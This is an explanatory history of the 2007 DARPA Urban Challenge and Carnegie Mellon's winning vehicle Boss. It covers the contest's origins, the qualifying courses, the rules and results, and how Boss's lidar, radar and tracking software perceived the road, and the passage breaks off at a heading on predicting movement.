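# The DARPA Urban Challenge of 2007 and Its Rule-Based Winner, Boss

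## What the Urban Challenge was and why DARPA held it

The DARPA Urban Challenge was a race for driverless vehicles. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense, held it on 3 November 2007 at a closed air base in Victorville, California. Eleven full-size vehicles had to drive a network of streets at up to 30 miles per hour and obey traffic law while sharing the road with one another and about fifty human-driven cars. Six of them completed the course. Boss, a Chevrolet Tahoe, was the fastest and won $2 million for Tartan Racing, a team from Carnegie Mellon University, General Motors, Caterpillar, Continental and Intel.

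The Urban Challenge was the third race in a series. DARPA ran the first two, under the name Grand Challenge, in the Mojave Desert in 2004 and 2005. Most of its reasons for holding the third race were the same as for the first.

### A goal from Congress and an unused power

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2001, Congress set a goal that one-third of the armed forces' operational ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. The passage appears in *Congressional Mandate*, a sheet DARPA issued for the first race. Most retellings broaden the goal. For example, *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (Urmson, Baker and colleagues, 2009), an account of Boss, extends it to all military ground vehicles. Congress also wrote of "unmanned, remotely controlled technology", so a vehicle that a soldier steered by radio would have counted. Most unmanned ground vehicles of the time worked this way,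 and the few that needed no operator were very slow. DARPA set a harder problem by requiring contestants' vehicles to drive with no human control.

DARPA became more determined to reach the goal as coalition convoys came under attack on Iraqi roads, according to Defense Media Network's *Jump-starting Innovation*. In a ten-year retrospective, DARPA (2014) described the long-term aim as vehicles that could replace men and women in hazardous military operations. The 2015 target "may have proven elusive", according to *DARPA Challenges Drive Dual-Use Innovation*, an article from the optics society SPIE.

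DARPA usually funds research through contracts, but it held a race partly because contracts had produced little. *Innovations from a Robot Rally*, by W. Wayt Gibbs in Scientific American, says that by 2002 more than a decade of military-funded work on autonomous ground vehicles had produced only a few slow and clumsy prototypes. The other reason was that Congress had given DARPA the power to award cash prizes, which it was not using. The agency could award up to $10 million a year, but any competition that paid out more than $1 million needed a senior Pentagon official's approval, according to its report to Congress (DARPA, 2006).

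Tony Tether, DARPA's director from 2001 to 2009, explained in a filmed interview of May 2007, DARPA's *Dr. Tony Tether*, why the agency chose driverless vehicles for a prize. The staff had collected many ideas for prizes, but each time they concluded that an ordinary contract would do the job. Driverless vehicles were different. Tether wanted a convoy that could drive itself, since roadside bombs were effective mainly because they killed people, but he also wanted more young Americans in engineering, which no contractor could supply. A car race was easy to enter because people already owned cars and could buy the computers, the sensors and even the motors to work the pedals, which existed for disabled drivers. That left only the software to develop. The prize law that DARPA quoted in the sheet on the mandate fits Tether's wish for more young engineers, since it concerns awards that promote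 science and engineering education.

AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, reported at the time of the first race that Tether also hoped to reach people put off by the Pentagon's purchasing bureaucracy. DARPA told Congress that a main attraction of the format was the pressure it put on teams to build complete and reliable systems. A research contract can pay for just a better sensor or algorithm, but in a race the whole vehicle has to work for hours at a useful speed. The format was also cheap for the agency. The 2005 race cost it about $7.8 million plus the prize, and many of the more than 1,000 members of the 43 teams that reached the qualifying round worked in their own time.

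DARPA had a stake in the races being seen as a success. In 2003 Congress had come close to taking away the agency's independence over Total Information Awareness, a data-mining programme DARPA had begun after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Tether denied having planned the races in response, but said in DARPA's interview that the Grand Challenge "really saved DARPA", and that by 2005 he knew he needed a vehicle to finish. Many outsiders watched the races, so the distances and times DARPA reported are more reliable than its conclusions about what they proved.

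### Two races in the desert

The first Grand Challenge took place on 13 March 2004, over 142 miles of desert between Barstow, California, and Primm, Nevada. The prize was $1 million for the fastest vehicle to finish in under ten hours. Fifteen vehicles started, and none came near finishing. The best, Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm, covered 7.3 miles (11.78 km), about 5 percent of the route, before it left the track in a hairpin turn. One vehicle hit a fence, another reversed when it encountered sagebrush, and some never moved. Some vehicles could follow satellite coordinates accurately but failed to sense obstacles, while others sensed obstacles well but also stopped for ones that did not exist.

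DARPA doubled the prize and ran the race again on 8 October 2005, on a different route of 132 miles. 195 teams applied and 23 vehicles started. Five completed the course, four of them within the time limit, and all but one of the 23 got further than Sandstorm had the year before. Stanford University's Stanley, a modified Volkswagen Touareg, won in 6 hours 53 minutes, averaging 19.1 miles per hour and finishing about eleven minutes ahead of the next vehicle. Some veteran roboticists had expected the challenge to go unmet for years, according to Scientific American's *Robot Race Backgrounder*.

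In its report to Congress, DARPA called the race largely a contest of software, because every vehicle that started was mechanically able to finish. That judgement seems right, but in the desert people could do much of the software's work in advance. Two hours before the start, each team received a computer file with 2,935 points along the route, one about every 72 metres, together with speed limits and the width of the permitted corridor. Carnegie Mellon's Red Team had thirteen route editors, three speed setters, three managers, a statistician and a strategist work on this file. They adjusted the path bend by bend, using satellite images and laser scans from nearly 3,000 miles of reconnaissance driving. By the time the vehicles left, people had made most of the decisions about route and speed, and the software had to follow the planned path and avoid obstacles.

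### What traffic added

Nothing like that is possible when the obstacles are other drivers. DARPA ended its 2006 report by noting that the desert races had not solved the problem of operating close to people in complex surroundings such as cities. The Urban Challenge took up at least part of that problem. In a December 2006 release, DARPA described the coming event as a set of simulated military supply missions. The planned course was about 60 miles, shorter than the desert routes, and mostly on paved roads with low speed limits, so it would put little mechanical strain on a modern car.

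The main difficulty was traffic. The 2004 race had no moving obstacles, and in 2005 the vehicles left at five-minute intervals and met only when one caught up with another. In 2007 they had to merge, turn across oncoming cars, park, find another way round a blocked road and take their turn at junctions, all under California traffic law. Urmson and colleagues note that a single unsafe or illegal manoeuvre could eliminate a vehicle.

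At a crossing where all four roads have a stop sign, the driver who arrives first goes first, and if two arrive together, the one on the left gives way. A vehicle can't get the right action from a map, because it depends on who else is there, when they arrived and whether they actually go when their turn comes. Merging also depends on other traffic, since the vehicle has to estimate the speed of an approaching car, judge whether the gap is long enough and move before it closes. A plan that was correct two seconds ago may now be dangerous. In 2007, some of the other drivers were computer programs written by rival teams, and nobody had tested these programs together at this scale.

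The move from desert to city driving made much of the earlier technology obsolete within two years. Scientific American reported that Stanford's 2007 entry used little of the software from its 2005 winner. The course was still simpler than a real city, with no pedestrians or traffic lights.

### How such a vehicle senses the road

Boss and its rivals relied on a few types of sensor, and driverless cars still use them.

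A lidar sends out a laser pulse and times its reflection. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has covered 60 metres, and the surface that reflected it is 30 metres away. By sweeping the beam, the sensor collects many such distances and builds a three-dimensional point cloud of its surroundings. A single beam covers too little of the scene. Several separate scanners cover more, but they must stay exactly aligned, or the computer detects obstacles that aren't there and misses real ones. In the 2005 qualifying round, the eleven laser sensors on one Jeep lost their alignment, and the Jeep ran over hay bales and caught fire. David Hall, who competed in that race in a two-man team, avoided the problem by fixing 64 lasers inside one housing that turned ten times a second. In trials, his sensor could detect an object the size of a person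 at up to 150 metres. Hall's company, Velodyne, sold the sensor, and seven of the eleven finalists in 2007 carried one, including Boss.

Radar works on the same principle, using radio waves. It gives a coarser outline than lidar and returns some false echoes, but it has a long range. It also measures speed directly, because a moving object shifts the frequency of the wave it reflects (the Doppler effect). This makes radar useful for detecting cars approaching from a distance.

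Both sensors locate things relative to the vehicle. To use a map, the vehicle also needs its own position. Satellite positioning (GPS) with a correction signal is generally accurate to better than a metre, but bridges and canyons block the satellite signals, and the reading sometimes jumps. Inertial sensors fill the gaps. Accelerometers measure changes of speed, gyroscopes measure turning, and a computer uses these measurements to work out how far and in which direction the vehicle has moved since its last good position. Small errors add up, so the inertial estimate drifts. GPS readings don't drift, though any one of them may be wrong, so combining the two gives a better position than either alone.

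### Rules, search and learning

The software that turns a car's sensor measurements into driving commands is usually modular. Engineers divide the task into parts that exchange data in a fixed form: perception (what is around the vehicle), prediction (where those things will go), planning (what to do about it) and control (the commands to steering, throttle and brake). Different people can then build and test the parts separately. Urmson and colleagues divide the 60 processes in Boss's software into four groups that differ slightly from these. The perception group included prediction. A mission planner chose the route through the road network. A behavioural layer chose manoeuvres, such as waiting at a line or changing lanes, and a motion planner worked out the exact path and speed and carried them out.

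Boss's behavioural layer was a family of state machines. A state machine is a program that is always in one of a fixed set of modes and changes mode when a stated condition is met. A much simplified one for a four-way stop might have three modes: approaching, waiting and crossing. When the front bumper reaches the stop line, the program switches to waiting. When the intersection is clear and every vehicle that arrived earlier has gone, it switches to crossing. An engineer can read such a program and see why the vehicle moved when it did, but somebody has to think of the conditions beforehand, including the unusual ones. Boss's programmers had planned for a driver who never takes their turn. After ten seconds of deadlock, Boss would take the right of way and creep forward at no more than 5 miles per hour.

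Somebody at Carnegie Mellon chose those ten seconds. Boss was rule-based in that its driving decisions followed conditions and thresholds that engineers had written. To make a learned planner, programmers instead build a model with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure alters the numbers until the model's choices resemble recorded human driving or earn a good score in simulation. A learned planner may also wait about ten seconds at a deadlocked crossing, but no line of code contains the ten, and it can be hard to find out why it waited. It may, however, cope with situations for which nobody thought to write a rule. The distinction applies more readily to parts of a vehicle than to whole vehicles. Stanley, for instance, had already used simple machine learning in 2005 to recognise smooth road ahead and speed up.

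"Rule-based" describes how Boss made decisions, but the vehicle also relied on search, optimisation and statistical filters. In car parks and awkward spots, its motion planner searched through combinations of position, heading and speed for a sequence of movements that would reach the goal without a collision. On ordinary roads, the planner generated a set of possible paths along the lane and picked the best based on smoothness and distance from obstacles and the centre of the lane. To track other cars, Boss used a Kalman filter, a standard statistical method that predicts where an object should be by now, then combines that prediction with a new, imperfect measurement, weighting each by its reliability.

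These methods calculate their answers from the situation at hand, so engineers did not have to foresee every path. But the methods depended on hand-written rules. The state machines set the motion planner's goals, and the filter worked properly only because engineers had added rules of thumb for each sensor, such as one that discarded a known type of false radar echo. Urmson and colleagues report no driving decision that came from training on data. But they wrote that many of the problems remaining after the race would be best suited to artificial intelligence and machine learning, because the models involved were too complicated to write by hand.

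Several kinds of evidence help show what Boss's victory meant for driving in real traffic. The race was a field trial that shows what eleven vehicles did on one course on one day. The teams' design papers explain how the software was meant to work, and the vehicles' logs help show why it sometimes did not. The record of driverless cars on public roads since 2007 is stronger evidence about ordinary traffic, though those cars differ from Boss in almost every part. Experiments that run hand-written and learned planners through the same situations can isolate the effect of the planner. Evidence of the contest's influence comes mainly from historians and participants, many of whom later built careers on the contest.

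## The contest as a test: course, rules and results

DARPA spent about six months choosing the eleven vehicles that raced on 3 November 2007, and it also chose the roads, the traffic and the penalties. How far the results apply to ordinary driving depends largely on those choices.

### From 89 teams to eleven

Eighty-nine teams registered, and each submitted a five-minute video and a technical paper on how it would build a safe and capable vehicle. According to PAVE's *2007 Urban Challenge*, an account by Princeton University's team, the video had to show the vehicle making an emergency stop, following a lane and passing a single parked car. In May 2007 DARPA picked 53 teams and began sending officials to watch their vehicles drive. *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008) describes these site visits as tests of simple urban driving, such as passing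 stopped cars and behaving correctly at intersections. That summer, Route Fifty's *Drive time* (2007) reported that DARPA planned to invite 30 teams to the qualifying event based on their scores. It eventually invited 36, and 35 took part.

A good score at a site visit did not always mean that a team was ready to race. In *A Perspective on Emerging Automotive Safety Applications*, McBride, Ivan and colleagues (2008) describe one finalist, Intelligent Vehicle Systems (IVS), a team from Ford, Delphi and Honeywell. They found that many teams had designed specifically for the visit, often with sensors, software or even vehicles they intended to replace before the qualifying event.

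The teams started with unequal resources. When DARPA (2006) announced the contest, it offered selected teams up to $1 million each for development in return for limited licence rights to the technology. Of the eleven teams that received this money, seven reached the final and five finished. Only one of the four finalists without a grant finished. DARPA chose the grant recipients on the basis of detailed proposals, so they were probably strong teams already, and these results don't measure how much the money helped.

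The University of Virginia (2007), whose team was among the 36, said in August that the top 20 would go through to the final, but on 1 November DARPA named only eleven finalists. It had decided that the other cars were not safe enough, according to Lehigh University's *Penn-Lehigh team makes it to finals of national “driverless” car contest*. Professional drivers and DARPA officials would be on the course, and an unsafe car could have hurt them. New Atlas' *Saturday's DARPA Urban Challenge finalists trimmed to 11 teams* adds that Tether wanted to be sure of a winner, and thought it would be "a great shame if one of the robots took out another robot".

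Six teams completed the course, which was 55 percent of the eleven finalists and 17 percent of the 35 teams at the qualifying event. If DARPA had admitted nine more vehicles that it considered unsafe, the proportion of finalists that finished would probably have been lower, and some of those nine might have knocked good vehicles out of the race.

### Three qualifying courses

The qualifying event took place in late October at the same former air base as the final. It had three courses, and at least one team, IVS, drove each twice.

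Course A tested merging. About a dozen cars with human drivers drove in both directions around an oval about 300 metres in circumference. The driverless vehicle had to turn left through gaps in the oncoming traffic, drive to a stop sign, pull out into traffic again and repeat the loop. Concrete barriers stood right at the edge of the lane. Urmson and colleagues write that this was the hardest of the three courses for many vehicles, because it required a lot of reasoning about moving obstacles.

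The IVS team called the merging test the "circles of death". Its vehicle, the XAV-250, was a Ford pickup truck about 7 metres long that took nine seconds to reach 10 miles per hour from a standstill through the tight turn. The truck had to merge onto a stretch of road only 60 metres long, and the team had read the rules as requiring several vehicle lengths of clear space. The truck would often find the road clear, start to move, and then stop short as another car came round the far bend. It still completed more than a dozen laps on each attempt. The traffic drivers sounded their horns to report aggressive driving, according to DARPA, and the contestants hit only one traffic car in all the days of testing.

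Course B was a 2.8-mile drive through a neighbourhood, with no moving traffic. It tested whether a vehicle could stay in its lane, find its way and get past obstacles, including a stretch of parked cars that DARPA called "The Gauntlet". The vehicle also had to pull into an assigned parking space between two other cars and back out.

On course C, human drivers set up a different arrangement of traffic at each of a series of four-way stops, and the vehicle had to work out when its turn came. DARPA then blocked roads, so the vehicle had to recognise the blockage, make a U-turn and plan another route. The IVS truck met a barrier just in front of a checkpoint, on what was in effect a circular road. The only legal way to reach the checkpoint was to turn round, drive the whole loop in the opposite direction and make a second U-turn on the far side of the barrier. The programmers had not thought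 of this case, so the truck tried to squeeze between the construction barrels and a tree in the next garden, and DARPA stopped it by radio.

Tether said the only major difference between the qualifying event and the final was that the final would have other driverless vehicles in the traffic. Many of the IVS team disagreed, as they felt the qualifying event included tasks that did not recur in the final. Both views have some merit. McBride and colleagues themselves say that course B closely resembled the final course, but nothing in the final was as dense as the traffic on course A. The qualifying event was therefore harder than the race in some respects, which makes it useful evidence in its own right.

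### The course and the rules

The course was mostly the street network of an abandoned housing area on the base. Most roads were paved, with one lane in each direction, though several had two lanes each way. The course also had traffic circles, car parks and two short dirt roads, one of which descended 50 metres. The speed limit was generally 30 miles per hour and in many places lower.

DARPA gave the teams two files. The route file was a digital map giving the GPS coordinates of lanes, stop signs, intersections and parking spaces. According to DARPA, teams received it on 1 November, but *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) states that they received it 24 hours before the race. The mission file listed the checkpoints a vehicle had to visit, in order, and teams received it five minutes before launch. Each team drove three missions, which differed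 from team to team. Each mission consisted of six or seven shorter trips that ended with a lap of an oval called the Main Circuit.

Because the mission file came late, teams did not know their routes in advance, and DARPA wrote that this made the race "a truly autonomous driving test". They did have information about the roads, however. DARPA supplied a high-resolution aerial image of the area, which allowed teams to improve the map by hand, according to Montemerlo, Becker and colleagues in *Junior*. Teams could also preview the course before race day. The leaders of the winning teams said afterwards that they had programmed in the GPS coordinates of points along the course, which DARPA allowed, according to MIT Technology Review's *MIT comes in fourth at Urban Challenge, plays by different rules* (2007). MIT's team had expected very little access to GPS, which is unreliable among tall buildings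 and which an enemy can jam, so it had built its vehicle to rely mainly on its sensors. As in the 2005 desert race, but to a lesser extent, people could prepare the fixed part of the problem by hand, and only the traffic was new to the software.

The number of human-driven cars is less certain than most accounts suggest. Before the race DARPA announced about 50, and Urmson and colleagues give the same figure. But DARPA later reported 30 Ford Tauruses with professional drivers, and "over 50 vehicles, both manned and unmanned" in all. A DARPA driver also followed each of the eleven contestants in a chase vehicle. The Tauruses, chase vehicles and contestants add up to 52, so the number of human-driven cars was probably nearer 40 than 50.

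The driver of the chase vehicle could pause the driverless vehicle by radio and let it continue later. In an extreme case, the driver could disable it, which shut off its engine. DARPA's control centre could also pause every contestant at once.

A vehicle's score was its time plus penalties. According to DARPA, officials judged how well each vehicle followed California's driving rules and added time for dangerous or mistaken behaviour. If officials paused a vehicle for something it had not caused, they did not count the pause. To complete the race officially, a vehicle had to finish all three missions in under six hours of adjusted time.

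DARPA published technical evaluation criteria in March 2007. The blog Nuit Blanche (2007) copied their headings, which include merging, left turns, emergency braking, defensive driving, traffic jams and loss of GPS. One team's code, which survives in the documentation of ROS, a software framework for robots, shows how exact some requirements were. The programmers set the distance from the front bumper to a stop line at one metre, the minimum clearance at one metre, and the length of a safety area before each stop line at 30 metres. Fletcher and colleagues mention a zone before intersections where vehicles were not allowed to overtake a queue, which is probably the same 30 metres.

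The rules also allowed vehicles to stop for at most ten seconds when it was unclear how to proceed. This is probably why Boss had a ten-second limit at deadlocked intersections, and why MIT's vehicle waited ten seconds behind a stationary car before overtaking became an option.

### Results

| Vehicle | Team | Official time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boss (Chevrolet Tahoe) | Tartan Racing, Carnegie Mellon | 4:10:20 | First, $2 million |
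| Junior (Volkswagen Passat) | Stanford | 4:29:28 | Second, $1 million |
| Odin (Ford Escape) | VictorTango, Virginia Tech | 4:36:38 | Third, $500,000 |
| Talos (Land Rover LR3) | MIT | About 6 hours | Fourth |
| Ben (Toyota Prius) | Ben Franklin Racing Team, University of Pennsylvania and Lehigh | Over 6 hours | Completed the course |
| Skynet (Chevrolet Tahoe) | Cornell | Over 6 hours | Completed the course |
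| Caroline (Volkswagen Passat) | CarOLO, Braunschweig | None | Retired after a collision with Talos |
| Knight Rider (Subaru Outback) | University of Central Florida | None | Left the road and drove into a carport |
| TerraMax (military truck) | Oshkosh | None | Went astray in a car park and headed for a building |
| XAV-250 (Ford F-250) | IVS | None | Waited too long at an intersection |
| AnnieWAY (Volkswagen Passat) | Karlsruhe | None | Froze at the entrance to a traffic circle |

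All five eliminations came during the first mission. DARPA stopped TerraMax just before it entered the base's old commissary. The other four eliminations were less dramatic.

McBride and colleagues report that their truck, the XAV-250, stopped at an intersection because its software mistook the crown of the road ahead, or a rain gutter, for a kerb. Normally the truck would have waited about 90 seconds and then relaxed the rule against crossing kerbs. But after the trouble on course C, the team had made that timer about ten times longer while testing a fix and had forgotten to change it back. When the team came to recover the truck, the planner had already found a valid path and was waiting for the timer to run out. DARPA had disqualified the truck for excessive delay, which the team considered fair.

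According to Urmson and colleagues, three of the six finishers needed no human intervention and the other three needed minor help. Those three included Talos and Skynet, which officials had to separate after a low-speed collision. "Intervention" here can't include pauses, since DARPA paused even the best vehicles many times.

DARPA has published two conflicting accounts of the finish. According to its archived account, Junior crossed the line first, at 1:43 p.m., and Boss a minute later. According to its present website, Boss crossed at 1:43 and Junior nineteen minutes later. The archived account is almost certainly right, because the Stanford Racing Team wrote on the afternoon of the race that Junior was first across the line. Somebody seems to have mistaken the nineteen-minute gap in official time for the gap at the finish.

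Accounts of the distance vary as well. DARPA had announced a 60-mile course (97 km), and Electronic Design's *Boss Collects $2 Million Paycheck In DARPA Urban Challenge* describes three missions of 20 miles each. Urmson and colleagues give the length of the final as 85 km, or 53 miles, and other accounts say 55 miles. The figures differ partly because each vehicle chose its own route. DARPA designed each team's missions to total 60 miles, but the mission file listed checkpoints rather than roads. Wrong turns and blocked roads made the drive longer, and Boss drove about two unnecessary miles after two mistaken U-turns. Sixty miles is best read as the planned distance and 53 as the Boss team's figure for the course as run.

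### What the course left out

The final included much of what makes driving in a quiet suburb difficult: intersections without lights, merging, left turns across traffic, parking, and slow or stationary vehicles. But Urmson and colleagues wrote that real cities are considerably more complicated, with "pedestrians, traffic lights, varied weather, and dense traffic", which the vehicles had not faced. The race also took place in daylight, and the speed limits were too low to test motorway driving.

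These omissions affected how teams built their vehicles as well as how DARPA tested them. A team with little more than a year to prepare had no reason to write software to recognise red lights if the course would have none. Urmson and colleagues warned of a similar problem with their own practice programme of more than 250 driving scenarios. They thought it too easy to "teach to the test" and end up with a vehicle that reliably passed the scenarios but could not cope with a varied world, so they added sessions in which other drivers could interact with Boss in ordinary but unscripted ways. The same worry applies to DARPA's published criteria, which described the required manoeuvres months in advance.

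The traffic was also easier than ordinary traffic because the Tauruses had professional drivers who knew they were sharing the road with experimental machines, and their cars had safety cages and racing seats. Urmson and colleagues noticed that people quickly adapted to the driverless vehicles and guessed at the reasons for their behaviour. But a contestant might also meet ten unfinished vehicles, which made the traffic harder because they behaved less predictably than most people do.

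Officials helped in ways that a vehicle on a public road could not count on. Shortly before Boss was due to start, its GPS receivers lost their signals, probably because of interference from a giant television screen nearby. DARPA switched the screen off after the team spoke to officials. When the XAV-250 first launched, it turned its wheels hard left, and officials let the team restart it. During the race, a chase driver paused Ben in time to prevent a collision with Knight Rider. DARPA needed such measures for safety, but the vehicles achieved their results with people ready to intervene. Without the pause button, there would probably have been more collisions and fewer finishers.

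### How much one race can prove

McBride and colleagues used the result to estimate a rough failure rate. If failures happen at random, at a constant average rate of α per mile, the chance of driving x miles without one is e^(−αx). Six of the eleven vehicles completed 60 miles, so e^(−60α) = 6/11, and α is about 0.010, or one race-ending failure every 100 miles. The 2005 desert race, in which 5 of 23 vehicles completed 132 miles, gives 0.012, and the IVS team had guessed about 0.01 from its own long test drives.

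The agreement is striking, but McBride and colleagues warn against relying on such small numbers. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for six successes in eleven attempts runs from about 23 to 83 percent, which is equivalent to between one failure every 40 miles and one every 330. The estimate also counts the three vehicles that needed help as successes. Counting only the three unaided finishers reduces the estimated distance between failures to 46 miles.

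The evidence from the final is even weaker for Boss alone. A vehicle that failed every 18 miles on average would have about one chance in twenty of completing 53 miles without a failure. Boss's clean finish therefore makes so high a failure rate unlikely, but 53 miles is too short a distance to show whether Boss would fail every 100 miles or every 10,000.

The contest can't show that Boss was as safe as a human driver. By McBride and colleagues' figures, Americans drove about 1.1 million miles for every injury, while all eleven vehicles together could have driven at most about 660 miles of the planned course. The IVS team concluded that people were about four orders of magnitude better at preventing minor accidents, but this compares unlike things, since a truck that freezes at an intersection has failed without hurting anyone. Comparing Boss's safety with a human driver's would require a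 record of crashes on public roads.

The race is better evidence of which vehicle was best. Boss beat Junior by 19 minutes, even though it lost time to its own mistakes. Urmson and colleagues estimated that human help on three occasions would have saved Boss about 15 minutes. They also calculated by simulation that the speed limits on the course would have kept Boss's average speed to 26.2 km/h at most, and it actually averaged 22.5 km/h. Because the vehicles had so little to gain from driving faster, the order of the leaders depended mainly on how much time each lost to hesitation, detours and penalties.

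One bad incident could delay a car by several minutes. Junior finished only seven minutes ahead of Odin, so Odin might well have beaten it if DARPA had run the race again the next day. Boss's first place is more secure because it also had the best record at the qualifying event, over several runs on three different courses, and Tether named Tartan Racing the top team before the final began. The two results are not fully independent, since they came from the same base in the same fortnight, but together they make luck an unlikely explanation for the win.

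It is hard to tell which part of Boss was responsible for its win, because the race compared whole vehicles with different sensors, budgets and amounts of testing. The closest thing to a controlled comparison was an unplanned one between MIT's Talos and the IVS team's truck, the XAV-250. Two months before the race, the IVS team gave up on its own software and adapted MIT's to its truck, which had different sensors. Talos finished fourth with that software, while the XAV-250 did not complete its first mission. The XAV-250 was running with fewer working sensors and a timer that somebody had forgotten to reset. McBride and colleagues suggested that in a future contest DARPA could give every team an identical vehicle, so that only the software would differ.

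## How Boss perceived the road and other vehicles

The fullest account of how Boss's parts worked is the 2008 paper by Urmson and colleagues, who built the vehicle. Because they were describing their own work, the paper is better evidence of the design than of how well it performed.

### The vehicle, its computer and its sensors

Boss was a 2007 Chevrolet Tahoe in which electric motors turned the steering column, pressed the brake pedal and shifted the transmission. The team replaced the third row of seats with racks of electronics but kept the ordinary controls so that a safety driver could take over during tests. The computer had ten dual-core 2.16 GHz processors, each with 2 GB of memory, which was enough computing power for the team to work on better algorithms instead of faster code. *Obstacle Detection and Tracking for the Urban Challenge* (Darms, Rybski and colleagues, 2009) reports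 that the core of the tracking software ran on a single 2.16 GHz processor. It typically took 150 milliseconds to turn a measurement into an updated list of objects, and a car at 30 miles per hour moves about 2 metres in that time. The software dropped data if the delay would have exceeded 300 milliseconds.

Urmson and colleagues count 17 sensors on Boss. Thirteen of them detected objects around the vehicle:

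| Sensor | Number | Maximum range | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne lidar, 64 lasers | 1 | 70 m | Three-dimensional shape of everything nearby |
| SICK scanning lidar | 3 | 80 m | Edges of nearby vehicles |
| IBEO scanning lidar | 2 | 300 m | Edges of vehicles further away |
| Continental fixed-beam lidar | 2 | 150 m | Traffic on crossroads |
| Continental radar | 5 | 200 m | Distant vehicles and their speeds |

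In their 2008 paper, Darms and colleagues give ranges of 120 metres for the Velodyne and 200 metres for the IBEO, based on the manufacturers' specifications.

Only the Velodyne had a tall enough field of view to measure objects in three dimensions, but its range was too short for merging at 30 miles per hour. In *Tartan Racing* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2007), a paper sent to DARPA in April 2007, the team calculated how far Boss needed to see. Boss needed about 7.5 seconds to turn onto a road and reach 30 miles per hour. In that time it would travel 51.5 metres along the road, while the traffic already there would travel 102.5 metres. A car 51 metres away when Boss pulled out would just catch up with it, so Boss had to see farther than that to leave a safe gap. The team therefore mounted a radar and a fixed-beam lidar in a rotating pod above each front door, and Boss turned the pods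 to look down crossroads.

The team relied on lidar and radar partly because of its members' skills. It also believed that in the Urban Challenge, direct measurements of distance and speed would be more useful than camera images, which contain more information but are harder to interpret. A single radar reading can show that an object 120 metres away is approaching at 13 metres per second. To get the same information from an ordinary camera, software must find the object in the picture, estimate its distance and compare pictures taken at different moments.

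Boss carried cameras, but the only use Urmson and colleagues describe for them is estimating the shape of unmapped roads, a function the team switched off for the race. The course suited lidar and radar because it had no traffic lights, whose colours neither sensor can detect. Stanford's Junior tracked other vehicles with laser range finders alone (Petrovskaya and Thrun, 2009, *Model Based Vehicle Detection and Tracking for Autonomous Urban Driving*).

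### From sensor readings to a list of objects

Each sensor had its own software module, and a central program combined the results. If a sensor stopped working, the program carried on with the others.

When a sensor produced new data, its module first obtained a prediction of where the objects already on the list should be at that instant. It then searched the data for features that might belong to a vehicle. In a lidar scan, these were straight edges, or pairs of edges that met at nearly a right angle, which could be the side or corner of a car. In radar data, they were points, each with a speed.

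Many features did not come from cars. Where the road rises, a flat lidar beam hits the surface and traces a line that can look like the side of a vehicle. Radar also picks up manhole covers and metal signs. The software immediately accepted any radar point that was clearly moving relative to the ground, since slopes and manhole covers don't move. It discarded any other feature that was too far from a road on its map. Within the Velodyne's range, it also discarded those that did not appear in a three-dimensional map of nearby obstacles.

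Beyond that range the software could not make the last check, so Boss would slow slightly for a distant manhole cover and speed up again once it was close enough to rule the object out. The lidar software also looked only for L shapes and sometimes found moving ones in bushes. *Classification and Tracking of Dynamic Objects with Multiple Sensors* (Darms, Rybski and Urmson, 2008) reports that considering an object's position relative to the road reduced these false alarms to nearly zero.

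The module then matched each remaining feature to the nearest predicted object, or proposed a new object if none matched. The software could describe an object as a box or a point. A box had a fixed length and width, a heading and a rate of turn, and could move only as a car does, along its length or in a curve. A point had a position, velocity and acceleration, but no shape. The box model was more informative, but it needed lidar data good enough to show which way the car was facing. When a car approaching an intersection was more than 150 metres away, only the radar in the pod detected it, so Boss tracked it as a point. Within 30 metres, up to four sensors could provide data for a box.

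The software chose between the two models by a vote among the sensors. For each model, it calculated what fraction of the sensors that were detecting the object and could support that model currently did so. If four sensors could support a box and three did, the box's score was 3/4. The software chose the box if its score reached a set minimum. Otherwise it chose the point if that model's score was high enough. If neither qualified, it kept the current model. A sensor had to propose the same new model several times in a row before its vote counted, which prevented noisy data from switching the model back and forth.

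The Kalman filter then updated the object's position and speed. Suppose the filter predicts that a car is 40 metres away, with a typical error of 2 metres, and a lidar measures 42 metres, with a typical error of 1 metre. The filter weights each figure by one over the square of its typical error, so the measurement counts four times as much as the prediction, and the new estimate is 41.6 metres. For a car within lidar range, Boss's radars supplied accurate speeds but had little effect on the estimated position.

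### What counted as a vehicle

The tracker kept two flags for each object. It set "moving" when the object's speed was significantly different from zero. It set "observed moving" after the object had been moving for about 0.4 seconds, and cleared it only after the object had been still for about ten seconds. A car that paused briefly in a queue therefore kept its "observed moving" flag, which distinguished it from a parked car.

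Repeated confirmation from radar was enough to suggest that an object was moving. If only lidar detected the object, the software ran a statistical test that assumed its true speed was below a minimum unless the data made that sufficiently unlikely. If a radar detected no movement in the object's supposed direction of travel, this overrode the other evidence. To count as "observed moving", an object also had to have travelled a minimum distance, because the filter's estimates were unreliable when tracking began. Raising the minimum speed reduced false alarms but caused Boss to miss slow cars. Requiring stronger evidence also reduced false alarms, but Boss then took longer to recognise that a car was moving.

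Boss's software never identified an object as a car. Darms, Rybski and Urmson (2008) explain in *A Multisensor Multiobject Tracking System for an Autonomous Vehicle* that most vehicles in the contest had extensive modifications, such as external sensors, which made them hard to recognise by appearance. Existing classifiers generally used camera images and relied on rules of thumb or training data. The team thought these classifiers worked well on motorways but less well in cities, where traffic can come from any direction. Recognising a car also would not have shown whether it was parked near a stop line or waiting its turn there. Because cars were the only moving objects the team had to plan for, Boss had less need to distinguish between kinds of object.

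Urmson and colleagues summarise the result as a rule that an object was a vehicle if it had moved recently and was in a lane or car park, and otherwise it was not. They report that Boss would therefore wait as long behind a barrel as behind a stopped car. But the rule as stated doesn't explain this, because a barrel does not move.

The planning software interpreted the tracker's list of objects differently at intersections and in lanes. At an intersection, it treated every object as a vehicle, whether or not the object had moved, to reduce the risk of Boss going out of turn. In a lane, it treated an object as a vehicle only if the tracker had flagged it as "observed moving" or it was close to the middle of the lane. Boss could therefore drive past a car parked at the kerb, but it treated a cone or barrel in mid-lane as a stopped vehicle.

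In the Urban Challenge, this kind of mistake usually only delayed Boss, since it had rules for getting past a stationary vehicle. On a street with pedestrians and cyclists, identifying objects correctly would matter more, because a person standing at the kerb, unlike a post, may step into the road. Urmson and colleagues concluded that driving in cities as well as people do would require a richer description of the world.

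### Predicting movement

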